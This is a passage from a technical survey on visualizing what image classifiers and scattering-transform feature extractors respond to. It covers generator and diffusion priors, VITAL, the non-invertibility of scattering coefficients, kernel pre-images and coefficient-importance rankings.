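where L is the usual training error and y the correct label. In other words, the network learns from the worst small alteration of each image. *Feature visualization* on such a network is straightforward: *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that maximising a single internal feature gave easily recognisable patterns, with no penalty and no post-processing. The same search often gave unsatisfying results on ordinary networks.

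This is useful evidence about the source of the noise. Adversarial training doesn't remove strides or pooling, so they can't be the whole explanation, and much of the noise must reflect what ordinary networks have learned to respond to. A constraint that hides the noise therefore also hides part of the classifier's behaviour. Retraining has a different drawback, because the readable picture describes the retrained network. Anyone who needs to understand the ordinary classifier still has to run the search on that one.

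### Generator networks

The remaining methods use a learned prior, a model of what natural inputs look like. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. They trained it to reconstruct photographs from 4,096 activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The training rewarded images that matched the original in pixels and features and that a second network could not distinguish from real photographs.

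The search then changes the code y and leaves both networks alone:

y* = arg max (r(G(y)) − λ‖y‖)

G(y) is the generated image, ‖y‖ is the length of the code, and λ is 0.005. The gradient passes back through the classifier, the image and the generator. After each update, the method clips the code's entries to a range based on the activations of real images. Each entry of the code affects many pixels at once, so a single step of the search can move an outline or recolour an object.

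The resulting images were by far the most realistic of their time. Nguyen and colleagues chose the penalty weight, step size and number of steps by how realistic the images looked. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

Image quality was best for CaffeNet itself, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for a 50-layer ResNet. The generator may have suited CaffeNet better, or the greater depth of the other networks may have weakened the gradients. The experiment could not separate these causes, so a blurrier image from one architecture is poor evidence that it has learned a less precise representation of the class.

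### Maximising a probability and drawing from it

All these methods have a common probabilistic reading. It uses the sum from the discussion of objectives, which gives the log-density of image and class together:

log pₖ(x) + log p(x) = log p(x, k)

A penalty R(x) amounts to assuming that p(x) is proportional to exp(−R(x)). *Plug & Play Generative Networks* turned this into an update with three parts, which the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues uses to compare methods:

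xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁∇log pₖ(xₜ) + ε₂∇log p(xₜ) + random noise of standard deviation ε₃

| Method | ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ | Implied p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1, 0, 0 | All images equally likely |
| Squared-length penalty | 1, λ, 0 | Independent, normally distributed pixels |
| Generator network | 1, 1, 0, applied to the code | Images the generator can draw, with codes near zero preferred |
| *Plug & Play Generative Networks* | All positive, applied to the code | Density of codes learned from data |

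Without the noise term, the update climbs to a maximum of p(x, k). If ε₁ and ε₂ both equal a small step ε and the noise has variance 2ε, the update instead produces a sequence of images that are approximately random draws from p(x | k), the distribution of natural images of the class.

In high dimensions, the maximum can look nothing like a typical draw. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in an image is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The single most probable image is all zeros, which is a flat grey. But a random draw nearly always has a length within a few units of 388, the square root of 150,528, so grey images practically never occur. A set of draws can also show variety that a single maximum can't. If photographs of a class include both close-ups and distant views, the set should include both, while a maximum gives one of them.

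### Diffusion models and staying close to natural images

Diffusion models are currently the most practical way to approximate draws from p(x). Zhou and colleagues use one to reformulate the whole problem. Instead of asking for one best image, they ask for a distribution q that has an average response of at least m and otherwise stays as close as possible to p. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over draws from q. The solution is

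q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βr(x))

where β ≥ 0 is just large enough to reach the required average. If r is log pₖ and β is 1, then q is p(x | k), so the probabilistic reading above is a special case.

Choosing the strongest dataset examples can change the distribution more than the formula does for the same average response. Let x be a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r(x) = x. To reach an average response of 2, the formula moves the whole distribution up by 2, with a KL divergence of 2. Keeping only the top 5.8% of draws, those above about 1.57, gives the same average but a divergence of 2.84. The selection also depends on an arbitrary cut-off, and many of the selected examples lie near it.

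Zhou and colleagues sample from q by estimating the finished image at each denoising step, computing the gradient of the response for that estimate, and adding it to the step. They tested the method on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a large vision network, and tuned the competing methods to reach similar activations.

| Method | Mean activation | Image quality (QualiCLIP) | Human rating, 1 to 4 |
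|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| Guided diffusion | 16.20 | 0.58 | 2.92 |

DiffExplainer also uses a diffusion model, but it searches for a text prompt, which limits it to what prompts can express. The ratings came from four people who judged how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced the images. Their descriptions also agreed more closely for guided diffusion.

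These results show that the images are clearer at a similar activation. They are weaker evidence that the raters identified the right concept, because these features have no known correct label. The image-quality score also favours any method that starts from a good image generator. Zhou and colleagues warn that a natural-image prior can miss evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural.

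### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) constrains the search with real photographs instead of a separate generator. It records how strongly each channel (the output of one filter across the image) in several layers responds to reference images, such as random training photographs of the class. It then searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution.

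The method compares two distributions by sorting both sets of values and matching them by rank. Suppose a channel's activations are 0, 1, 2 and 9 in a reference image and 5, 0, 7 and 6 in the synthesised one. The targets for 5, 0, 7 and 6 are then 1, 0, 9 and 2. The mean squared difference is (16 + 0 + 4 + 16)/4 = 9, and gradient descent on the image reduces it. An image with twenty dog faces would have too many high activations to match the reference, so the method discourages the repetition that is a problem for other methods.

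Görgün and colleagues measured recognisability by classifying the images with both the network under study and CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text. The results for a ResNet50 follow.

| Images | ResNet50 picks the intended class | CLIP picks the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
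| Real photographs | | 69.1% |

DeepInversion, which predates VITAL, raises the class score while matching simpler statistics of the activations than VITAL does. In a study with 58 participants, people's own descriptions of an image came much closer to the correct class name with VITAL.

MACO's 29.4% is surprisingly low, since Fel and colleagues had found that six other classifiers recognised between 48% and 97% of its images. The studies used different networks and image sizes, and the gap suggests such scores depend heavily on the set-up.

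A more basic problem with these measures is that a real photograph of the class would do very well on all of them while revealing nothing about the classifier. VITAL's objective for a class contains no class score. The optimisation instead matches the activations that typical photographs of the class produce, including those from their backgrounds, whether or not the final layer uses them. For internal units, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. In one case, this removed background patterns from the image for an ear detector. They also applied the weighting to classes, but it isn't the default there.

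A more readable image does not necessarily help people more than a photograph would. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites earlier evidence that synthetic images offer little advantage.

### Separating the prior from the classifier

The stronger the prior, the harder it is to tell whether a detail came from the classifier or from the prior. To see how this information is lost, suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In natural inputs, each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, much as lawnmowers and grass tend to appear together. One classifier's score is x₁ alone, and another's is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

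| Class score | Best input with a penalty of half the squared length | Best input with the true log p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.95, 0.95) |

With the weak prior, the two classifiers produce clearly different inputs. With the accurate prior, the inputs are almost the same, and both contain a large x₂. The first classifier never uses x₂, which appears in its input only because it usually accompanies x₁. The inputs in the second column are more realistic but less informative about the classifiers.

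Zhou and colleagues show something similar with real images, using a diffusion model guided by both a DINOv3 feature and how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. As they increased the prompt's influence, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the content of the images changed markedly. Very different natural-looking images can therefore produce nearly the same activation, and which of them appears depends on something other than the feature.

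To separate the two influences, Nguyen and colleagues kept their generator fixed as the prior and changed the classifier. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. For one network they cut the copied images into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. Although the generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, its images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or blurred detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal.

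This is good evidence that the generator doesn't impose whole objects, natural colours and sharpness on everything. But the alterations were large, and the researchers judged the results by eye. We can't tell from the experiment whether the grass under a particular lawnmower came from the classifier.

Testing whether the grass around a synthesised lawnmower comes from the generator or the classifier would take a more specific control. The investigator could train a second classifier on lawnmowers pasted onto random backgrounds, then repeat the search with the same generator, starting code and settings, and stop at the same class probability. If the grass is still there, it probably came from the generator. If it disappears over several starting codes, it was probably added because it raised the original classifier's lawnmower probability. Matching the class probability matters because the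 generator's prior determines more of the image when the classifier's gradients are weaker.

A detail missing from a synthesised image is sometimes more informative than the details it shows. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. The generator could draw birds well, so its limits probably didn't explain their absence. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

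## Why the coefficients of a nonlinear feature extractor do not translate back into a signal

When a classifier's score is linear in the signal, its weights drawn as a waveform are the preferred input. Weights on scattering coefficients cannot be turned into a waveform by running the scattering transform backwards, because the transform loses information and no signal produces a list of coefficients that looks like the weights. This is true even though every step of the transform is a known formula and the weights show which coefficients raise the score of a class. The search methods described so far avoid the problem by passing every candidate input through the whole model.

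### From samples to coefficients

The transform uses wavelets, which are short oscillations that average to zero. Saito and Weber chose the "Mexican hat", a central peak with a dip on either side. Stretched copies respond to slow changes in a signal and compressed copies to fast ones. Their classifier uses only second-order coefficients, which take six steps to compute.

1. Slide a wavelet ψ₁ along the signal. At each position, multiply the two sample by sample and add up the products.
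2. Replace every result with its absolute value.
3. Slide a second wavelet ψ₂ along this new list in the same way.
4. Take absolute values again.
5. Slide a smooth averaging window φ along the result.
6. Subsample, which means keeping only some of the positions.

Leaving out the subsampling, the formula is

S(x) = | |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂ | ⋆ φ

where ⋆ stands for the convolutions in steps 1, 3 and 5. Saito and Weber had 14 choices for the first wavelet and 11 for the second, which makes 154 pairs. They also thinned the list by a factor of 1.5 after each wavelet and by 8 at the end, so 128 samples became 7 output positions. Seven positions for each of 154 pairs gives the 1,078 coefficients.

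Averaging after step 2 instead gives a first-order coefficient, and averaging the raw signal gives a zeroth-order one. Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, explains that the absolute value is necessary because a filtered signal swings above and below zero, so its average over a long window is close to zero whatever the signal contains. The absolute value turns the swings into a positive curve with an informative average.

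A coefficient's path is the pair of wavelets used to compute it. Suppose a 100 Hz tone swells and fades five times a second. Filtering it with a complex wavelet tuned to 100 Hz and taking the absolute value gives a curve of the tone's loudness. The average of this curve over a second is the same for the swelling tone as for a steady tone of the same mean loudness. A second wavelet, tuned to 5 Hz and applied to the curve, responds to the swelling, so the coefficient with the path (100 Hz, 5 Hz) is large for the swelling tone and near zero for the steady one.

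This reading depends on the type of wavelet. *Exponential decay of scattering coefficients* (Waldspurger, 2016) describes how the absolute value moves a signal's energy towards lower frequencies, which is why the second frequency in a path is normally the lower one. The argument applies to wavelets that respond more strongly to positive frequencies than to negative ones, as complex wavelets can, and it may fail for real wavelets such as the Mexican hat. Weber saw the difference in a test signal made of a sine wave with two jumps. The largest Mexican-hat coefficients had a first frequency of about 9.5 Hz and a second of about 21.8 Hz. The absolute value of a 9 Hz oscillation has 18 peaks a second, so the second wavelet was probably responding to those peaks and not to changes in the original signal's amplitude.

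Most applications stop at the second order. In *WaveScat*, Xuan, Carbone and colleagues (2026) used scattering to detect synthetic speech, and found that the first and second orders together contained over 99% of the scattering energy. Adding the third order raised their error rate from 14.2% to 14.9%.

### Stability to shifts and small warps

The transform's insensitivity to certain changes is deliberate. Suppose a warp moves the part of the signal at time u by a distance g(u). Mallat gives the bound

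‖S(warped x) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m (G/2ᴶ + G′) ‖x‖

Here G is the largest distance moved, G′ the largest rate at which that distance changes, 2ᴶ the width of the averaging window, m the number of wavelet steps and C a constant. Mallat leaves out a term that depends on how abruptly the stretching varies. If the window is 64 samples wide, shifting the whole signal by 2 samples gives G = 2 and G′ = 0, so the bracket is only 0.03. A 1% stretch contributes 0.01 through G′ and a small amount through G.

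This is often useful for classification. The bells, cylinders and funnels in Saito and Weber's data start anywhere between sample 16 and sample 32, while neighbouring output positions are about 18 samples apart (1.5 × 1.5 × 8). The feature extractor therefore removes much of the variation in starting time, so the classifier does not have to learn to ignore it.

The filters are also fixed in advance, so only the classifier needs training. Saito and Weber used 100 training signals per class and report that scattering outperforms deep networks when training data are scarce. According to Mallat, a deep network usually needs several hundred examples per class. Xuan and colleagues, who had forensic uses in mind, also valued fixed filters because an expert can inspect them and reproduce their output.

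A wider averaging window makes the coefficients more stable but removes more detail. When Xuan and colleagues widened the window from 4 to 256 audio samples, the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.8%. They conclude that synthetic speech is detectable from very brief irregularities, which a wide window smooths over. They may be right, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging, because widening the window also adds slower wavelets, and a later step averages over the whole clip anyway.

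### Different signals with the same coefficients

The simplest wavelet takes the difference between each sample and the next. The signal (0, 1, 2, 3, 0) climbs gradually and drops suddenly, like a bell, while (0, 3, 2, 1, 0) jumps and then declines, like a funnel. Their differences are (1, 1, 1, −3) and (3, −1, −1, −1). Both lists average to zero, a problem that taking the absolute value is meant to solve.

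The absolute differences are (1, 1, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 1, 1), which both average 1.5. A second round of absolute differences gives (0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0), which both average 0.67. More rounds would not distinguish the signals, because each list for the second signal is the first signal's list in reverse, and an average ignores order.

The absolute value and the averaging lose different information. The absolute value removes the sign of each difference. If a signal starts at 0 and its absolute differences are (1, 1, 1, 3), it could be any of 16 signals, because each of the four steps could go up or down. Knowing the signs would leave only one. With complex wavelets, the absolute value removes the phase, which determines where an oscillation peaks. Weber mentions an earlier method that reconstructs the input of a scattering transform, but it has to store the signs or phases during the forward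 calculation.

Averaging then removes the information about where each change occurred. Infinitely many signals produce the same two remaining numbers, and the table lists a few of them.

| Signal | Absolute differences | First-order average | Second-order average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 3) | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| (0, 3, 2, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| (0, −1, −2, −3, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 3) | 1.5 | 0.67 |
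| (0, 0.5, 2, 3.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5) | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| (0, 1.5, 3, 1.5, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 6, 6, 6, 6) | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 2 |

All six signals change by the same total amount. The second-order average adds a measure of how unevenly that change is spread, as the last two rows show.

In practice, a scattering transform retains many more than two numbers. Even in the small example, averaging the absolute differences separately over each half gives (1, 2) for the bell and (2, 1) for the funnel, so they can be distinguished. Saito and Weber's classifier has seven positions per path. But a signal and its negative have the same coefficients above the zeroth order, however many paths and positions there are.

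How much of a signal can be recovered from its coefficients in practice depends on the signal and the averaging. Mallat tested this by starting from random noise and adjusting it until its scattering coefficients matched those of a chosen image. With averaging over the entire image, the formula in the paper gives about 2,000 coefficients for a 256 by 256 image, which has 65,536 pixels. An image with few large wavelet responses was recovered almost perfectly, apart from its position. The reconstruction of a motorcycle picture, whose wavelet responses were less sparse, was very different from the original and lost the patterns needed to recognise it. Reducing the averaging until there were as many coefficients as pixels gave good reconstructions, but then the coefficients varied nearly as much between images of one class as the pixels did.

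For textures, the result was a new image with much the same texture. This fits the interpretation in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, where Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) treat a texture image as one random sample from a process that could have generated many others. On this view, a scattering coefficient estimates an average property of the process. Two photographs of the same gravel should have nearly equal coefficients, even if no stone is in the same place in both. The coefficients therefore describe what the photographs have in common and can't be matched to one in particular.

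Zhang and colleagues call a network that carries out this calculation fully interpretable. That is a fair description of the algorithm, since each step has a known purpose. But knowing these purposes does not provide a waveform for a given coefficient, and Saito and Weber point out that the only explicit information available about a coefficient is its path.

### Lists that no signal produces

Even if the extractor gave every signal a unique list of coefficients, the classifier's weights would not necessarily translate back into a signal, because there may be no signal whose coefficients equal those weights.

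A classifier's weights cannot be read as target values for the coefficients, most clearly when a weight is negative. Second-order coefficients are averages of absolute values, so no signal can produce a negative one, but a trained classifier normally has weights of both signs. A negative weight means that a large coefficient counts against the class.

Replacing the negative weights with zeros would not guarantee that a matching signal exists. In the five-sample example, call the first-order average a and the second-order average b. Each absolute difference is used in at most two of the second-round differences, so b cannot exceed 8a/3. The target a = 0, b = 1 contains no negative number, but no signal produces it, because only a constant signal has a = 0 and its b is also 0.

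The same restriction is far more severe at full size. Each of Saito and Weber's signals has 128 samples, which determine all 1,078 coefficients, so the coefficient lists that signals can produce form a set of at most 128 dimensions in a 1,078-dimensional space. A list chosen without regard to the transform, even one with no negative entries, will almost certainly fall outside that set.

A related difficulty is that neighbouring wavelets cover overlapping frequency ranges. This prevents gaps between them, but a signal that excites one usually excites the others as well. For example, suppose two linear filters on a signal of two samples have values (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The signal (0.6, 0.8) gives responses of 1 and 0.96. Keeping the first response at 1 while reducing the second to 0 requires the signal (−2.14, 2.86), which has more than three times the magnitude, changes sign and looks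 like neither filter.

Weber found that raising one ordinary wavelet coefficient while suppressing the rest produced an extremely oscillatory signal that looked nothing like the wavelet, even before any absolute values were taken. It is easy to make the same mistake with a sparse weight vector, because most of its entries are zero. A zero weight means that the classifier ignores the coefficient, not that the coefficient should be zero.

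A more sensible question is which actual signal has coefficients with the highest weighted sum. This question has an answer once the signal's length is limited, but finding the answer requires a search.

### Gradients that depend on the input

The gradient is the usual substitute for weights when a function is nonlinear. For a linear wavelet coefficient, Weber shows that the gradient is the wavelet, moved to the relevant position. This gradient is the same for every input, so the most efficient small change for increasing the coefficient is to add a copy of the wavelet.

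In the five-sample example, the intermediate samples cancel in the average of the plain differences, so the average is (x₅ − x₁)/4 and its gradient is (−0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0.25) for every signal. The gradient of the average absolute difference, however, depends on which differences are positive.

| Signal | Signs of the differences | Gradient of the first-order average |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2, 3, 0) | +, +, +, − | (−0.25, 0, 0, 0.5, −0.25) |
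| (0, 3, 2, 1, 0) | +, −, −, − | (−0.25, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.25) |

The two signals have the same coefficient, but following one gradient raises the fourth sample, while following the other raises the second. Both gradients are correct, because each makes an existing peak taller.

The gradient also jumps when a difference between neighbouring samples changes sign. In the signal (0, 1, x, 1, 0), the third sample is a slight bump when x = 1.01, and its gradient entry is 0.5. When x = 0.99, it is a slight dent, and the entry is −0.5. A change of 0.02 in that sample therefore reverses the direction in which it must move to increase the coefficient. As long as no difference changes sign, the gradient stays constant and the coefficient is an ordinary weighted sum. Each pattern of signs has its own set of weights, and even five samples give 16 patterns.

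For a first-order scattering coefficient at output position i, the derivative with respect to sample j is

Σₗ φ(i − l) · sgn((x ⋆ ψ)(l)) · ψ(l − j)

The sum runs over positions l, and sgn is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the filtered signal there. The sum therefore depends on the signal x, whereas it would be a fixed pattern if sgn were always +1. A second-order coefficient has two such sign terms, one inside the other. Where the filtered signal is zero, the absolute value has no derivative, and Weber sets sgn to 0. Complex wavelets replace the sign with a phase, which changes gradually except where the filtered signal passes through zero.

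Weber computed gradients at several test signals, mostly with the Mexican hat wavelet. At a single spike, the gradients of the low-frequency first-order coefficients were copies of the wavelet, but from about 5 Hz upwards smaller copies appeared around the main one. At a signal with several bumps, the gradient had a small copy for each bump. At a pure tone of 31.25 Hz, the gradient of any coefficient whose wavelet covered that frequency oscillated at 31.25 Hz, inside an envelope set by the averaging window. Each gradient shows how to increase a coefficient from a particular starting signal, and much of its shape comes from that signal.

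At a constant signal, the gradient is zero for every path except the plain average. A gradient search that started from a blank signal, as Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image, would therefore never move. The jumps are also one reason Saito and Weber searched without gradients.

Normalisation can introduce further dependence between coefficients. Before classification, Weber divides each layer's coefficients by their overall size, because the layers differ greatly in magnitude. If two coefficients are 3 and 4, dividing by their length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the second to 8 reduces the first to 0.35, although the part of the signal it describes has not changed. Weber therefore interprets the coefficients within a layer without normalising them.

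### The pre-image problem in kernel methods

The same difficulty has been known since the 1990s in kernel methods, which are unrelated to wavelets. A kernel method maps each input to a list of features, possibly infinite, without writing the list out. Instead, a formula called the kernel computes the inner product of two such lists directly from the inputs. Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most in this feature space. To remove noise from an image, one can map it to feature space and keep only its components along the main directions, but the result is a point in feature space rather than the image the user wants.

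A pre-image of a point in feature space is an input whose features equal that point. In *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces*, Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues (1998) warned that the results of kernel PCA "need not have pre-images in input space". For example, suppose a number x has the features (x, x²). The inputs 1 and 3 have the features (1, 1) and (3, 9). The average of these is (2, 5), which has no pre-image because the square of 2 is 4, not 5.

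One remedy is to accept the input whose features are nearest to the target, which for (2, 5) is x = 2.22. *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA* (N'konzi and Klus, 2026) proposes another, which works because many kernels can represent the input coordinates as functions in the feature space. An inner product then recovers the input without a search. In this example, that means taking the first feature, which gives x = 2. The two methods agree whenever an exact pre-image exists, and they differ here because (2, 5) has none.

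N'konzi and Klus also prove that, for kernels whose function space contains the input coordinates, different inputs always have different features. A pre-image is then unique if it exists, but many points in the feature space still have none, so these kernels have only one of the two problems that scattering has. Similarly, *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) notes that for many common kernels an exact pre-image is easy to compute if it exists, but typically it does not. *Multi-view Kernel PCA for Time series Forecasting* (2023) notes both problems, that a pre-image may not exist and may not be unique.

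The usual response is to approximate, but the approximations bring their own assumptions. N'konzi and Klus report that the nearest-point search can be numerically unstable and sensitive to its starting point. A common alternative is to train a second model to predict inputs from features, which is easy to set up because mapping any input to its features produces a training pair. *Curveball Steering* (2026) adjusts a language model's internal activations in a kernel feature space, then must convert the result back into ordinary activations. It uses a learned inverse for some data and, for others, an average of known examples weighted by how close their features are to the target.

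An average of examples can only blend what is already in the dataset, so it works like the learned priors used for images. It is also risky when several different inputs have similar features. For example, a signal and its negative have the same scattering coefficients, so if both are in the dataset, their average is zero.

Kernel denoising is easier than turning a classifier's weight vector back into a signal, because its target starts as the features of a real, noisy image and usually stays fairly close to them. The weight vector did not start as the features of any signal, so there is no reason to expect a real signal whose features are close to it.

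### What an importance ranking gives

Many studies rank the coefficients instead of translating them back into a signal. Tawhid, Rafe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Interpretable Schizophrenia Biomarker Discovery and Classification*, using electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, from 84 adolescents, 45 of whom had schizophrenia. They cut the recordings into two-second pieces and obtained 352 scattering coefficients for each of 16 electrodes, or 5,632 in all. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, correctly classified 90.5% of participants when tested on people left out of its training.

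To see which coefficients mattered, they applied SHAP, an attribution method that measures how much each feature changes the prediction in combination with the others. A typical top-ranked entry was first-order path 17 at electrode T5, which identifies a place on the head, a frequency band and an averaging window of about one second. This helps a researcher know where to look, but it does not show what the electrical signal looks like, when within that second something happens, or whether the important feature is a burst, a steady rhythm or a sharp edge.

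The ranking also depends on the method. The top five SHAP coefficients were all first-order, but when Tawhid and colleagues tested each coefficient separately for a difference between patients and controls, 78.5% of the 1,255 significant ones were second-order. The two methods' electrode rankings correlated only moderately (0.43), and that correlation could well be due to chance (p = 0.097).

The researchers take the large share of second-order coefficients among the significant ones as a sign that schizophrenia mainly affects how brain rhythms rise and fall, not their average strength. But 73% of all the coefficients were second-order. By the study's figures, about 24% of the second-order coefficients were significant, against 18% of the first-order ones, a much smaller contrast than the large share suggests.

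Of the 1,255 significant coefficients, 1,253 were lower in patients. A general drop in signal amplitude would produce this pattern without any change in how the rhythms rise and fall, because halving a signal halves both its first-order and second-order coefficients. Dividing each second-order coefficient by the first-order coefficient from the same first wavelet would remove the effect of amplitude and give a fairer test.

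Overlap also makes individual ranks unreliable. If two coefficients u and v are always equal, the scores 2u and u + v give identical predictions, yet v has no importance in the first and half the importance in the second. The Lasso penalty, which Saito and Weber used to keep the number of nonzero weights small, is the same for both scores because it depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 in each case. When two coefficients are nearly equal, small chance variations in the training data can determine which one keeps its weight, so a coefficient at the bottom of a ranking may carry almost the same information as one at the top.

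## Finding the signal pattern behind a single coefficient

Once an importance ranking has picked out a scattering coefficient, the next step is to find the signal shape that makes it large. Researchers have done this in several ways, starting from different information to answer different questions.

| Method | Starting information | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One signal | Which small change to this signal raises the coefficient fastest? |
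| Reconstruction with stored signs or phases | One signal and the signs or phases of its filtered versions | Which part of this signal produced the coefficient? |
| Learned inverse | A dataset and a list of coefficients | Which signal of this kind has these coefficients? |
| Phase retrieval | Wavelet magnitudes before averaging | Which signal has these magnitudes? |
| Inversion by optimisation | All the coefficients of one signal | Which other signals have the same coefficients? |
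| Pseudo-inversion | The choice of a coefficient | Which signal of a given length makes it largest? |

### Gradients at chosen signals

The gradient takes the least computation of these. For first-order coefficients, much of its shape comes from the signal at which it is computed, but second-order gradients were more consistent across signals. Weber computed second-order gradients with the Mexican hat wavelet at a pure tone, a single spike, a flat-topped pulse and white noise. For the path with a first frequency of about 100 Hz and a second of about 1.1 Hz, all four gradients were fast oscillations inside a slow envelope. The envelope had a large central lobe and a smaller one on each side, like the absolute value of a Mexican hat, and it narrowed as the second frequency rose.

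Four very different signals gave similar envelopes, which is good evidence that the envelope is a property of the path. At a fifth signal, made of several bumps, the gradient consisted of small wavelets at the bumps, so the envelope was visible only at those points. Paths whose second frequency is higher than the first were difficult to interpret this way. This is a serious limitation for the Mexican hat wavelet, whose largest coefficients can lie on such paths.

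### Reconstruction with stored phases

Cotter and Kingsbury (2017), in *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks*, worked backwards from a coefficient to an image. Their transform has 243 output channels: 3 colour averages, 24 first-order paths and 216 second-order paths. For each channel, they found the nine photographs in a standard test collection that produced the strongest response. They ran each photograph through the transform, recorded the phases that taking absolute values removes, and set every coefficient except one to zero. They then reconstructed an image from the remaining coefficient in three steps.

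1. Spread the coefficient over the area that its averaging window covers.
2. Restore the recorded phases.
3. Apply the wavelet filter in reverse.

A second-order coefficient requires running steps 2 and 3 twice, for the second wavelet and then for the first. First-order coefficients produced edges in the direction of the wavelet. Second-order coefficients also produced edges when both wavelets had the same direction, but they produced checkerboards when the directions were far apart, such as 15° and 105°.

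These are the steps of backpropagation, so apart from details of interpolation, the resulting picture is the gradient at that photograph multiplied by the coefficient. The five-sample signals (0, 1, 2, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 2, 1, 0) had the same first-order coefficient but different gradients, so working backwards gives each a picture with its peak in a different place. The position of the peak comes from the stored signs, not from the coefficient. Mahendran and Vedaldi make the same criticism of a related neural-network method, which copies the positions of the strongest activations from the forward pass instead of inferring them.

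The method has the advantage of using real images, so it shows what made the coefficient large in practice, which may not be the most efficient way to increase it.

### Learned inverses and phase retrieval

A trained network can supply the missing information instead. Angles and Mallat (2018), in *Generative networks as inverse problems with Scattering transforms*, trained a generator G to minimise the average of

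‖x − G(Φ(x))‖₁

over a set of training images. Φ(x) is a shortened and rescaled list of the image's scattering coefficients, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute pixel errors. With an averaging window about 16 pixels wide, the full transform has 1.63 coefficients per pixel, and with a window twice as wide it has 0.67. Angles and Mallat therefore expected the transform to be invertible in the first case but not in the second.

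A generator trained on faces fills in missing information with features typical of faces, so it is a poor guide to a list of coefficients that no face produces. *Modelling nonlinear dependencies in the latent space of inverse scattering* (2022) notes that when Angles and Mallat fed their generator random lists of independent, normally distributed numbers, the images did not closely resemble the training data. It argues that averaging over 16 by 16 pixels is not enough to give real coefficients such a simple distribution. A list with a single nonzero coefficient would be even less like the training data.

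Phase retrieval needs no training data. In *Phase retrieval for wavelet transforms*, Waldspurger (2015) recovers a signal from the magnitudes of its complex wavelet transform, working from low frequencies to high.

1. For the two lowest frequency bands, list every set of phases that fits the magnitudes, and keep the pair that could come from one signal.
2. For the next band, introduce two auxiliary wavelets, one tuned slightly lower than the band's own wavelet and one slightly higher. The known magnitudes determine the product of their outputs (with one of them conjugated).
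3. Estimate the lower output from the bands already recovered, which cover almost the same frequencies. Divide the product by it to obtain the higher output.
4. Refine the result by local optimisation and move up to the next band.

The division in step 3 is unreliable when the lower output is close to zero. If the product is 6 and the lower output is 2, the answer is 3, and an error of 0.01 in the lower output hardly changes it. If the product is 0.06 and the lower output is 0.02, the answer is still 3, but the same error can change it to 2.

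On random signals of up to 10,000 samples, the reconstruction error was usually two or three times smaller than the noise Waldspurger added to the magnitudes. Sums of a few sine waves were harder to reconstruct because their transforms contain many small values. With 256 samples and 0.01% noise, the error exceeded the noise in about 10% of trials.

These errors compare magnitudes rather than signals because very different signals can have nearly equal magnitudes. *Phase retrieval for the Cauchy wavelet transform* (Mallat and Waldspurger, 2014) shows how to construct such signals, although it also proves that the magnitudes for one family of wavelets determine the signal up to a global phase, meaning one phase shift applied to every frequency. In one example of nearly equal magnitudes, reversing the sign of one of two distant high-frequency bursts barely changes any magnitude, because few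 wavelets overlap both bursts.

Phase retrieval also requires the magnitude at every sample, but a scattering transform outputs only local averages of the magnitudes. In 2021 Weber thought the algorithm was a reasonable basis for inverting the scattering transform, but knew of no paper that had used it that way.

### Inputs that a representation cannot distinguish

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstruct photographs from their representations by starting from random noise, as Mallat did with scattering coefficients. Different starting points produce different images, and the differences show what the representation leaves out. The variation could also come from failed searches, so they compared 24 starts for each of 24 photographs. With all but the strongest smoothing, the matching errors had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, which suggests that the images matched the representation equally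 well.

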